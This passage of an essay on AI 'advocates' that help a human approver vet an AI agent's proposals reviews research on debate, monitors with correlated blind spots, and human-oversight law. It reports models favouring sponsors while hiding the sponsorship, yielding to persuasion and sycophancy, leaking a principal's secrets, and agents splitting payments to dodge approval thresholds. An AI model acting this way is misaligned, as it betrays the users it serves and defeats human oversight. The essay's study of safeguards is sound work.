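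| Experiment with human judges | How often the single adviser was right | Accuracy with a single adviser | Accuracy with both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 50% | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 50% | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 75% | 55% → 69% | 55% → 73% |
| Carro and colleagues | 50% | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Judges did better in every row when they heard both sides, but the advantage was small where the single adviser was usually right. Scores were highest in the experiment that showed judges verified quotations from a text. The quotations may have helped by giving judges reliable evidence to compare, but the questions and participants also differed across experiments.

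### Critics and rhetorical tricks

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the experiment closest to Maria's situation. One AI system proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker AI system then judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five combinations of models tested and made no difference in the other two.

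Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Letting the two sides answer each other had no measurable effect.

Elasky and colleagues think the critic helped only some judges because two conditions must hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two combinations where the critic made no difference, the judges checked less when they had a critic and seemed to summarise its claims instead. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but both conditions make sense for human approvers too. An AI advocate will probably know more about contracts than Maria does, but it will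 be harder to get her to check its claims.

A critic can also be misled. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 initially got 84% of the claims right, but only 77% after a stronger model had argued with it for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. An AI advocate that discusses the contract with Maria's agent could similarly be talked out of a correct objection, so it should finish its own reading before it looks at the agent's case.

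People can still be swayed by rhetoric when they hear two sides. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its argument, adding jargon or reasoning fallaciously. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. They also didn't test people who read only one side, who might have been even easier to sway.

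Only 30% of participants who might have noticed a trick could say which side had used it, and those who could were less likely to believe that side. The order of speaking mattered more than the tricks. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Maria's agent normally speaks first because it makes the request.

### One adviser or two sides

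These results support giving Maria one advocate that is free to agree with the agent. She has already heard the case for the deal, so the advocate gives her a second opinion without a staged debate. If its job were to attack every proposal, it would argue against good contracts as well as bad ones, and she would soon learn to ignore it.

One adviser is enough only if it is usually right, because people tend to follow its advice even when it is wrong. The advocate can reduce this danger by giving the strongest reasons for and against the pledge before its own opinion. Two opposing advisers would make more sense when nobody has tested the advocate, or when it may miss the same things as the agent.

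How the advocate presents its advice also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

This finding conflicts with the view that, to free someone from another party's influence, an adviser must say whether a deal is wise. One way to satisfy both is to have Maria read the evidence on page 212 and write down what she thinks of it before she sees the advocate's opinion.

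Maria can check some of the advocate's claims much more easily than others. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes two ways a person's check of an AI system's answer can fail. The check may let a false claim through, or the person may carry it out incorrectly. If the advocate warns Maria about page 212, she can turn to that page, and both failures are unlikely. If it tells her that the other 399 pages contain nothing dangerous, she would have to read them all to be sure. She therefore has better grounds to act on its warnings than on its reassurances.

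The agent doesn't need the last word. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, and Kenton and colleagues found that judges did no better with three rounds of argument than with one. These judges were AI systems, and people might benefit more from a longer exchange. But each reply would give the agent another chance to influence Maria. The agent could instead send one written response to the advocate, and the advocate would correct any mistakes in its own report before Maria read it.

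### Stakes, values and influence

Much of this research aims to produce better signals for training AI systems. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a solution, a critique and a rebuttal to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, it gave the first evidence that training by debate makes models less prone to exploit flaws in how they are rewarded. For training, it is enough to know how often a judge picks the right answer. Maria needs more from an advocate, and the experiments do not test several of her needs.

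The participants had almost nothing to lose. Liu and colleagues paid an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict. People might read more carefully when their own building is at risk, or less carefully when they face a deadline and badly want the deal. Khan and colleagues also limited each transcript to 900 words, while Maria's advocate would have to decide which few of 400 pages to show her.

Each question also had a right answer, which the researchers needed to measure accuracy. No one can look up whether Maria should risk the premises her father built. An advocate can tell her how likely she is to lose them, but she decides how much that matters. An advocate trained only on questions with right answers might treat her attachment to the building as an error to correct.

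A decision can also be accurate without being free from influence. An advocate that frightened Maria into refusing a bad contract would score perfectly in most of these experiments, even though it would only have replaced one influence on her with another. Liu and colleagues came closest to separating the two, because they gave the rhetorical tricks to the side arguing for the correct answer as often as to the other side.

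Researchers could measure an advocate's effect on the agent's influence in a similar way, without knowing which decision is correct. They would show everyone the same contract, but give some people the agent's most persuasive pitch and others a plain description. Suppose 80% approve after the pitch and 50% after the plain description, so the pitch raises approval by 30 percentage points. If it raised approval by only 5 points among people who also had an advocate, the advocate would have removed most of the pitch's influence. The researchers would also have to vary the advocate's wording to find out how much of that influence the advocate had replaced with its own.

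## How an AI advocate can be captured

An AI advocate could do well in experiments and still end up serving the agent's side once a company sells it and people rely on it. It has no career to protect, but its developer needs revenue, the agent may control what it reads, and its training may have given it the same weaknesses as the agent. A flaw in an AI advocate can also affect everyone who uses it, whereas a captured solicitor harms only his own clients.

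### One developer for both systems

Maria's easiest choice would be an advocate from the company that made her agent. Kapoor and colleagues argue that large technology companies are likely to dominate the market for agents because they already have huge numbers of users, can buy or obstruct smaller rivals, and can design their products to work best with one another. The same reasons apply to advocates. Even if Maria chose an independent advocate, her agent's maker might later buy it.

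A developer that makes both the agent and the advocate has a reason to want approvals, because an agent that users keep refusing is hard to sell. The advocate can be captured without anyone planning it. Suppose the company's engineers notice that customers stop using the agent when the advocate raises many objections. They might make the advocate object less often and sincerely think they are removing false alarms.

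The two systems would probably also share a language model, which creates a bias even without a commercial motive. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had AI models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

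One advantage of a shared developer is that it can give the advocate complete records of what the agent did. An outside company could have the same records if a rule required the agent's maker to hand them over.

### Payment from sellers and employers

Companies have started earning money from chatbot ads. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks the ads were reportedly earning revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

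*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models behave when a sponsor's interests conflict with a customer's. Each model acted as a booking assistant and chose between a cheap flight and one that cost almost twice as much, from an airline that paid the booking company a commission. The company's instructions encouraged the model to favour sponsors but didn't require it. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

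A model that rarely favours sponsors may still fail to disclose the sponsorship when it does recommend a sponsor's product. In a separate test of disclosure, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied real people rather than simulated customers. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

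| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

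The detection score is the average share of correct answers when participants named the books they thought the shop had promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. Warnings and labels made the promotion easier to detect, but sponsored choices fell only slightly, and that drop could be due to chance. Only about a third of participants preferred their book to a $1 bonus, but most of that third still kept it after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups.

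Choosing a book is a small decision, and people might be more suspicious when a building is at stake. The models were also following instructions, so neither experiment shows that companies secretly give such instructions. But the experiments show that a few lines of text can make a helpful assistant promote products, and that telling customers about this may not protect them, so a notice on Maria's screen would not be enough if her advocate earned a fee from the supplier.

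The purchasing clerk's advocate could be under pressure even if no commission were involved. Her employer would pay for the advocate, and the manager who wants the queue cleared might help decide whether to renew the contract. If the advocate stopped too many purchases, the company supplying it could lose the customer, just as a solicitor who warns too many wives may lose a bank's referrals.

### The duty of loyalty

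Agency law would forbid a human agent from doing what many of these models did. An agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that the agent's duty of loyalty requires everything he does in that role to be for the principal's benefit. In one of the paper's examples, a principal sends her agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and he finds them for $9,000. He can't charge her $10,000 and keep the difference, even though she would be getting what she asked for at the price she expected. The duty covers cases like this because a principal can't list everything she doesn't want her agent to do.

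Riedl and Desai describe an AI version of the problem. A user wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds one seller offering it for $425 and another for $450, and buys from the second because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may be satisfied, since she never hears about the cheaper offer.

A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, but when an AI advocate does it, it is less clear who has broken a duty. Software can't agree to act for anyone, and the threat of a fine or lawsuit doesn't deter it. Any duty therefore has to fall on a company, which may never have agreed to act for the user.

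The legal definition also depends on control. Maria gives her agent its tasks, but the company that runs it writes standing instructions that she can't see, and can change them overnight. A court might find that the company fits the definition of a principal better than Maria does. The agent would then be acting loyally toward the company by buying the $450 item. The clerk's position is simpler because her employer is meant to be the principal, though her manager's wishes may differ from the employer's interests.

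Standard training doesn't solve this problem. Developers generally train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which leaves open whose interests come first when the user and the company disagree. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that computer science's idea of an agent lacks duties about loyalty and conflicts of interest, and that developers should add these duties to training. Desai and Riedl would use agency law to identify the harms that engineers should prevent, without treating software as a human agent.

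The company that provides Maria's advocate could settle the legal question by agreeing in writing that she is the advocate's only principal. The agreement wouldn't make the model act in her interest, but she would know whom to sue if it didn't.

### What the advocate sees

An advocate that works only for Maria can still fail her if it reads only the agent's summary. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much an AI reviewer depends on seeing the original material. In one case, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system answered that the passages it had found didn't give the cost. A reviewer that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same reviewer also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

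On a larger set of examples, Kumar and colleagues compared three reviewers using a score on which guessing earns 0.5. The best reviewer scored 0.587 without the source material, while the worst scored 0.775 with it. The most expensive reviewer cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, so paying for a better model didn't make up for the missing source. Similarly, no advocate could reliably find the clause on page 212 without seeing the page.

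An agent could also weaken the review by supplying more than the advocate needs. Mixing the right source with ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors the reviewer found by 2 to 5 percentage points. When the reviewer checked summaries of news articles, adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the gain in precision from having the article. An agent that sent Maria's advocate a digest along with the contract might therefore make the advocate's review worse, even if the digest was accurate.

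With only the most relevant 11% of the source, however, the reviewer still found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole. That would be about 44 of Maria's 400 pages, but the advocate would have to select them itself, because an agent that selected them could leave out page 212.

The agent's log has a similar weakness. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under audit can't establish that nothing is missing. Technical safeguards can show that nobody altered the log afterwards, but not that the agent recorded everything.

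### Persuasion by the agent

An advocate that has the right documents may still believe the wrong party. In *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026), seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1, read transcripts of sales calls and judged whether each deal was worth pursuing. In 31 calls, the salesperson said the order fitted the customer's budget or timetable, but according to the company's own records it didn't. The models accepted between 87% and 97% of these deals.

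But the models had only the transcripts, so they had no evidence against the salesperson. Balakavi also accepts that the experiment doesn't prove that the salesperson's claims caused the errors. It does show that the models accepted an interested party's claims when they could have treated them as unconfirmed. Giving a small, older model the records made it suspicious of good deals as well, and its accuracy fell from 41% to 18%.

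Stronger models can resist someone whose interest is obvious. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had models play an auditor estimating a figure in a client's accounts. Someone then told the model, without giving a reason, that its estimate was too high or too low. When the client's finance chief pushed for the client's preferred figure, no version of GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave way in any trial. But a colleague of equal rank significantly shifted the average estimate in seven of the 12 model configurations, and so did a reviewer from another firm.

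Maria's agent works for her, so an advocate might treat it more like a colleague than like an opponent such as the supplier. The salesperson in Balakavi's study was also on the same side as the company using the model, which may help explain why the models were so trusting.

The agent may not need to argue to capture the advocate. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that agents built on six leading models were highly susceptible to nudges, which are small changes in how a screen presents a choice. More reasoning changed which nudges worked best but didn't remove the effect.

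An advocate that talks with the agent might also reveal what Maria is thinking, including what worries her. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines loyalty as both resisting manipulation and protecting information that the other side could exploit. In some of the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 changed its financial recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency. In others, it disclosed a tenant's budget while negotiating the rent. The risk of such leaks is another reason for the agent to learn only Maria's answer.

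### Telling the approver what she wants to hear

The agent can also influence the advocate through Maria, even if the two systems never interact. If the agent has made her keen on the deal, an advocate that tries to please her will end up supporting the agent. AI researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. Wang cites research that traces it to training on people's preferences, which reward agreement. Maria would probably rate her advocate within minutes of reading its advice, when good news is most welcome, but she might not learn for years that the pledge was a mistake.

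Wang's experiment also shows how models respond to pressure from someone they serve, though that person was a boss rather than a customer. When the partner in charge of the audit disagreed without giving a reason, the average estimate shifted significantly in nine of the 12 configurations. The GPT-6 versions and Opus 5.5 gave way almost only when the partner wanted a more cautious figure. Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and some of the open-weight models gave way in both directions. If this carries over to contracts, an impatient Maria could talk some advocates out of a warning but not others.

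The models that move only towards caution aren't necessarily safe either. If Maria were nervous, such an advocate might encourage her fears and lead her to lose a good contract. That would be bad advice, even though it wouldn't serve the agent.

An advocate can also be too stubborn. Wang cites evidence that suppressing sycophancy can make models worse at changing their minds when they should. If Maria reports that the supplier has agreed to delete page 212, her advocate should revise its advice. Wang recommends allowing a model to revise its judgement only in response to new evidence. Maria's advocate could follow that rule and show her which new fact changed its advice. It would keep its warning if she said only that she really wanted the deal.

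### Shared blind spots

An honest and well-informed advocate is still of little use if it overlooks whatever the agent overlooked. Two reviewers have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Suppose each misses a share *p* of bad actions, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that the misses are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The share that both miss is:

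p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If each reviewer misses 10% of bad actions, 1% get past both when *r* is 0, but 6.4% do when *r* is 0.6.

An honest agent proposes a bad action only when it has missed the problem itself, so Maria needs her advocate to catch the problems her agent misses. The advocate would miss 10% of them if *r* were 0, and 64% if *r* were 0.6. An advocate that catches nine out of ten bad contracts in a general test could therefore miss most of the bad contracts her agent recommends.

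#### How alike AI models are

Kim and colleagues examined how often models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had more options, it was 42% compared with 13%. Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. (The 60% is not a value of *r*. It describes what happens once both models are wrong, while *r* concerns how often they are wrong together.)

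Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure counts only agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" reports that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison included only models from different developers. If this trend has continued, the best agent and the best advocate on the market may share many blind spots.

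The studies by Kim and Goel rely mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now well over a year old. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests a task closer to an advocate's work. Models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the pieces, according to the experiment's logs. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

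A second developer's model therefore seems to help, but the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a good reviewer, not because it came from a different developer. A small, cheap model from another developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of AI reviewers of research papers, also suggests that models from different families may do better together, even if one is bad at checking numbers.

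#### Overlap between people and a checker

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers measured how well a similar pair of reviewers, a person and an automated checker, caught dangerous commands. Anthropic published how many each caught in total and how many each caught that the other missed. The rest of this table follows from those figures.

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
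| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Anthropic did not analyse the overlap between the testers' mistakes and the checker's, so the following calculation is not the company's. Testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have refused about the same share of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker allowed, or about 16. They refused only six, or 5.2%. Adding a human reviewer to the checker therefore reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110, rather than to the roughly 100 expected if the mistakes were unrelated.

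The testers and the checker missed different shares of commands, so finding *r* requires a more general formula for the share that both miss:

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This gives an *r* of about 0.09, which is small partly because testers missed so many commands. Even if they had approved every command the checker allowed, those misses would have kept *r* to about 0.14 at most.

Some commands probably looked harmless to both people and the checker. But six is a small number, and Anthropic doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a few, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the overlap. The result is also weak evidence about two AI systems, which could overlap more because they may have learned from much of the same text.

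### Safeguards

Using an advocate from a different developer removes the most obvious conflict of interest, provided that the two companies have no deal with each other. It does less about shared blind spots, because capable models from rival companies can still make the same mistakes. It would be better to choose the advocate by measuring how much its mistakes overlap with the agent's. If the agent and advocate each miss 10% of bad actions, and the correlation *r* between their misses is 0.6, then 6.4% of bad actions get past both. A weaker advocate that misses 20%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, would reduce this to 2%. However, the advocate also has to be good enough to find errors, as Song's results with the cheap reviewer illustrate.

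Separate access to information helps against both omission and persuasion, so the advocate should read the supplier's copy of the contract before the agent's account. Balakavi also tested a check in which a model extracted plain facts from the sales call, such as the quantities and the budget, and ordinary code compared them with the company's records. This caught 28 of the 31 bad deals, whereas a model that read the transcript and gave its own verdict caught two. Code could similarly compare the value of Maria's building with the most her firm could owe the supplier, but it couldn't assess whether the supplier is likely to treat her fairly.

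As with pension advisers, the advocate's fee should not depend on what Maria decides, and its provider should take no money from sellers. *Just Ask for a Table* found a defence for people stuck with a sponsored assistant. Adding a short request for a table to the user's message cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. But the test involved flights, which are easy to compare on price. Maria would have to know which terms to put in the table, and she wouldn't know to ask about a minimum order that rises every year.

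A flat fee also leaves the risk that the advocate will favor whoever decides whether to renew its contract. The clerk's employer could reduce this risk by basing renewal on how well the advocate tells good purchases from bad ones in tests, and by keeping the renewal decision away from the manager who wants the queue cleared.

Liability would give the provider a reason to care about bad advice that customers never notice. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) questions whether incentives, monitoring and enforcement will control AI agents the way they control human agents, because AI agents work at enormous speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. It proposes liability as one of the principles for governing them. The incentive would have to apply to the provider, since the software has nothing to lose.

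A claim against an AI advocate's provider could be easier to prove than one against a solicitor. A wife often has only her memory of a short meeting, but a provider can keep every conversation, and a court could compare thousands of them to see whether the advice favoured certain sellers. But liability is also less reliable at this scale, because one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once and bankrupt a small provider, leaving Maria with nothing. A rule could require insurance, as British law does for people who advise employees on settlements, though insurers may hesitate to cover so many losses with a single cause.

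Developers can also train models to be loyal. Huang and colleagues had a small model negotiate against another AI system that tried to work out the principal's secrets from the model's replies. The model's reward was its score for task progress minus half its score for leaked information. Other training examples rewarded it for ignoring manipulative evidence. In single exchanges, the larger trained model's leakage fell by 31 to 44 percentage points, and its accuracy under manipulation rose by up to 29 points. However, the opponent didn't learn during training, and the test scenarios were of the same kinds as the training scenarios. A capable agent might find tactics the advocate had never encountered.

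Planted tests could show whether the other safeguards work. Before Anthropic made its automated checker the default, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the checker against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then tried others Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the checker missed fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some tests secret matters because a developer could otherwise improve its score without improving the product.

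Testers could plant a test for each route to capture. To look for bias towards sponsors, they could choose a supplier at random to be the sponsor, much as the flight and book experiments did, and see whether the advice shifts in its favour. To look for sycophancy, they could have the approver object without giving a reason. To look for missing information, they could remove a dangerous clause from the agent's summary. They should also plant good proposals, to catch an advocate that rejects everything.

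Shared blind spots are the hardest to test for, because people who write bad contracts as tests will tend to include dangers they can think of. The most useful test cases would be real proposals that the agent recommended and later turned out badly. Testers would need to collect new ones whenever the agent or the advocate switched to a new model, since the switch could change which mistakes they share.

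## Which AI actions should require an advocate, and what could serve instead

Even a good advocate costs money and takes time, so a rule should require one only for some actions. European and British law already require human involvement in some decisions that AI systems make or recommend. These laws show how far legislators have gone to protect people from meaningless approval.

### Human oversight in current law

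The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment, policing and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the Act's rule on human oversight, as amended in July 2026. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

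Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. The organisation using such a system can't act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check for police, migration, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers look at the same screen, because they may make the same mistakes. With the best display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, requiring two reviewers to approve each request would let through about 6% of unsafe requests if their mistakes were unrelated, but 24% if they always made the same mistakes.

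The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products.

Article 22 of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. An organisation can make them only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under regulators' guidelines, human involvement must be more than "a token review". In 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A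 recommendation can therefore count as the automated decision even when a person formally makes the final one.

Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber for breaking this rule by deactivating drivers' accounts without adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal.

Britain now allows most automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The person affected must be able to find out about such a decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services, which need only give a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so Maria's click would meet it even if she understood nothing.

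The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asks whether a human can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Its *Meaningful human involvement* found that many employers using automated recruitment tools did not meet this test. These employers said hiring managers made the decisions, but managers often rejected low-scoring applicants after a glance, or without looking at all. The ICO treats those rejections as automated, even if the same manager weighed the high-scoring applications carefully.

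None of these laws requires advice independent of the system's supplier. The two people who confirm an identification can both work for the organisation using the system, and the supplier designs or specifies the oversight measures. In Britain, the human who intervenes comes from the organisation that made the decision. The European Commission's *Article 26*, another part of the AI Act, comes closest to requiring an outside check. Police who use biometric identification to search for a suspect generally need authorisation from a court or a similar authority within 48 hours at the latest. But that authority makes the decision itself rather than advising the police.

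These laws also mostly protect someone other than the approver. A hiring manager's review, for example, protects the applicant, but Maria is the approver and needs protection herself. Her supply contract probably falls outside all of these laws, because it concerns her firm's property and isn't a use the AI Act treats as high-risk.

British ministers could require independent advice in some cases without a new Act. With Parliament's approval, they can add safeguards for automated decisions about individuals or specify what counts as meaningful human involvement. The ICO is also developing rules for agents. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that it is collecting evidence for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

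### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

*TechDispatch #2/2025*, by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, argues that adding a human to an automated process often changes little. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Staff had the authority to override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

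Clearer explanations from Maria's agent, the easiest alternative to an advocate, may not solve the problem either. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated when people rely heavily on the system's recommendations. It also wants regular outside audits of oversight, and discusses a proposal for "institutionalised distrust", under which organisations would rotate their overseers, have several people decide together and publish tests of whether oversight works. These measures could show that approvers perform badly across many decisions, but they wouldn't help Maria with the decision in front of her.

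A requirement for effective oversight is also hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. It is much easier to check whether Maria received independent advice than whether she understood the contract, though it is still hard to decide when that advice should be required.

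### Four possible triggers

Singapore's government framework for AI agents suggests requiring human approval for four kinds of action: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, behaviour unusual for the agent, and anything the user has marked. The criteria for requiring independent advice have to be narrower, because people can handle many of these approvals by themselves.

The first candidate is the size of the possible loss. American courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand formula, which Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies to AI. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The same reasoning suggests when advice is worth its cost. If advice costs *B*, a share *h* of proposals are harmful, the advocate would stop a share *q* of those, and each would cause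 a loss *L*, then advice is worthwhile when:

B < h × q × L

Suppose 2% of proposals are harmful and the advocate would stop half of those. A solicitor who charges £2,000 is then worth paying only if the possible loss is above £200,000. For a £20 AI advocate, the threshold drops to £2,000. These percentages are only for illustration, and *B* should include good deals lost through delay. But the calculation gives a way to decide how high the stakes must be before an advocate is required, which the argument for advocates lacked. It also shows that cheap AI advocates would justify a much broader rule than solicitors could.

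Irreversibility is a poor trigger by itself, because nobody can unsend an email but most emails don't matter. Size is also a poor trigger by itself, because Maria can easily reverse a large transfer between her own accounts. It would be better to ask what she would still lose if she changed her mind a week later, which accounts for both irreversibility and stakes.

A conflict of interest makes a bad recommendation more likely, but Maria may not know that the agent's developer earns a fee. The developer would have to declare the fee, and shouldn't be able to rely on her approval if it doesn't. But a small commission on printer paper wouldn't justify an advocate, and an agent with no conflict can still be wrong. A conflict is therefore most useful as a reason to lower the threshold for requiring an advocate, perhaps from £2,000 to £500.

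The approver's inability to restate the action comes closest to the real problem. The software could ask Maria to describe in her own words what the agent will do and the worst that could happen. If she can't, she almost certainly doesn't understand the action, but a good answer may only show that she understood the agent's summary or that the agent coached her. She should therefore have an advocate if she fails, and even if she passes when the stakes require one. Someone other than the agent's developer should write the question, because the developer would have a reason to make it easy.

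### Simple rules and case-by-case judgment

A simple rule could always require an advocate for certain actions, such as pledging property, guaranteeing a debt or giving up a legal claim, and set a threshold for all others. Ordinary code could apply most of this rule before the agent acts. The supplier would know in advance whether Maria needed advice, much as a bank can now tell from the paperwork whether a loan like Catherine Waller-Edwards's calls for it.

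Alternatively, someone could judge each case by looking at the contract, Maria's experience and the agent's behaviour. This could be more accurate, but it would take almost as much work as the advice itself, because the assessor would have to understand the 400 pages to know whether Maria does.

An agent could get around a simple rule, even without intending to, by splitting a £19,000 payment into ten payments of £1,900, each below a £2,000 threshold. Code could add up payments to the same recipient, but the agent might use several recipients. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of many actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do.

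If the rule covers only pledges, the agent could also achieve the same result by proposing that the firm sell the building to the supplier and rent it back. The list should therefore cover effects as well as legal forms, for example by including any action that could lead the firm to lose its premises. Courts could settle doubtful cases afterwards.

Simple rules also cover people who don't need help, such as a property lawyer who pledges her own office. The ICO faces a similar problem, because an automated decision to freeze a bank account can be serious for one customer and trivial for another. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator's draft guidance encourages organisations to protect everyone unless they can confidently tell which people would be seriously affected.

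A rule requiring advocates could make exceptions only for facts that are easy to check, such as that the approver waived advice before the agent proposed anything, or that her own solicitor had already negotiated the contract. Case-by-case judgment could still be used to add an advocate when something looked wrong. But if a developer could also use it to remove one, the developer would have an incentive to overstate how well informed its customers were.

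An advocate could review a random sample of actions below the threshold, which would make it riskier for an agent to split a payment to stay below it. The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds mistakes only after they have taken effect, so it suits reversible actions.

### Advice on whole plans

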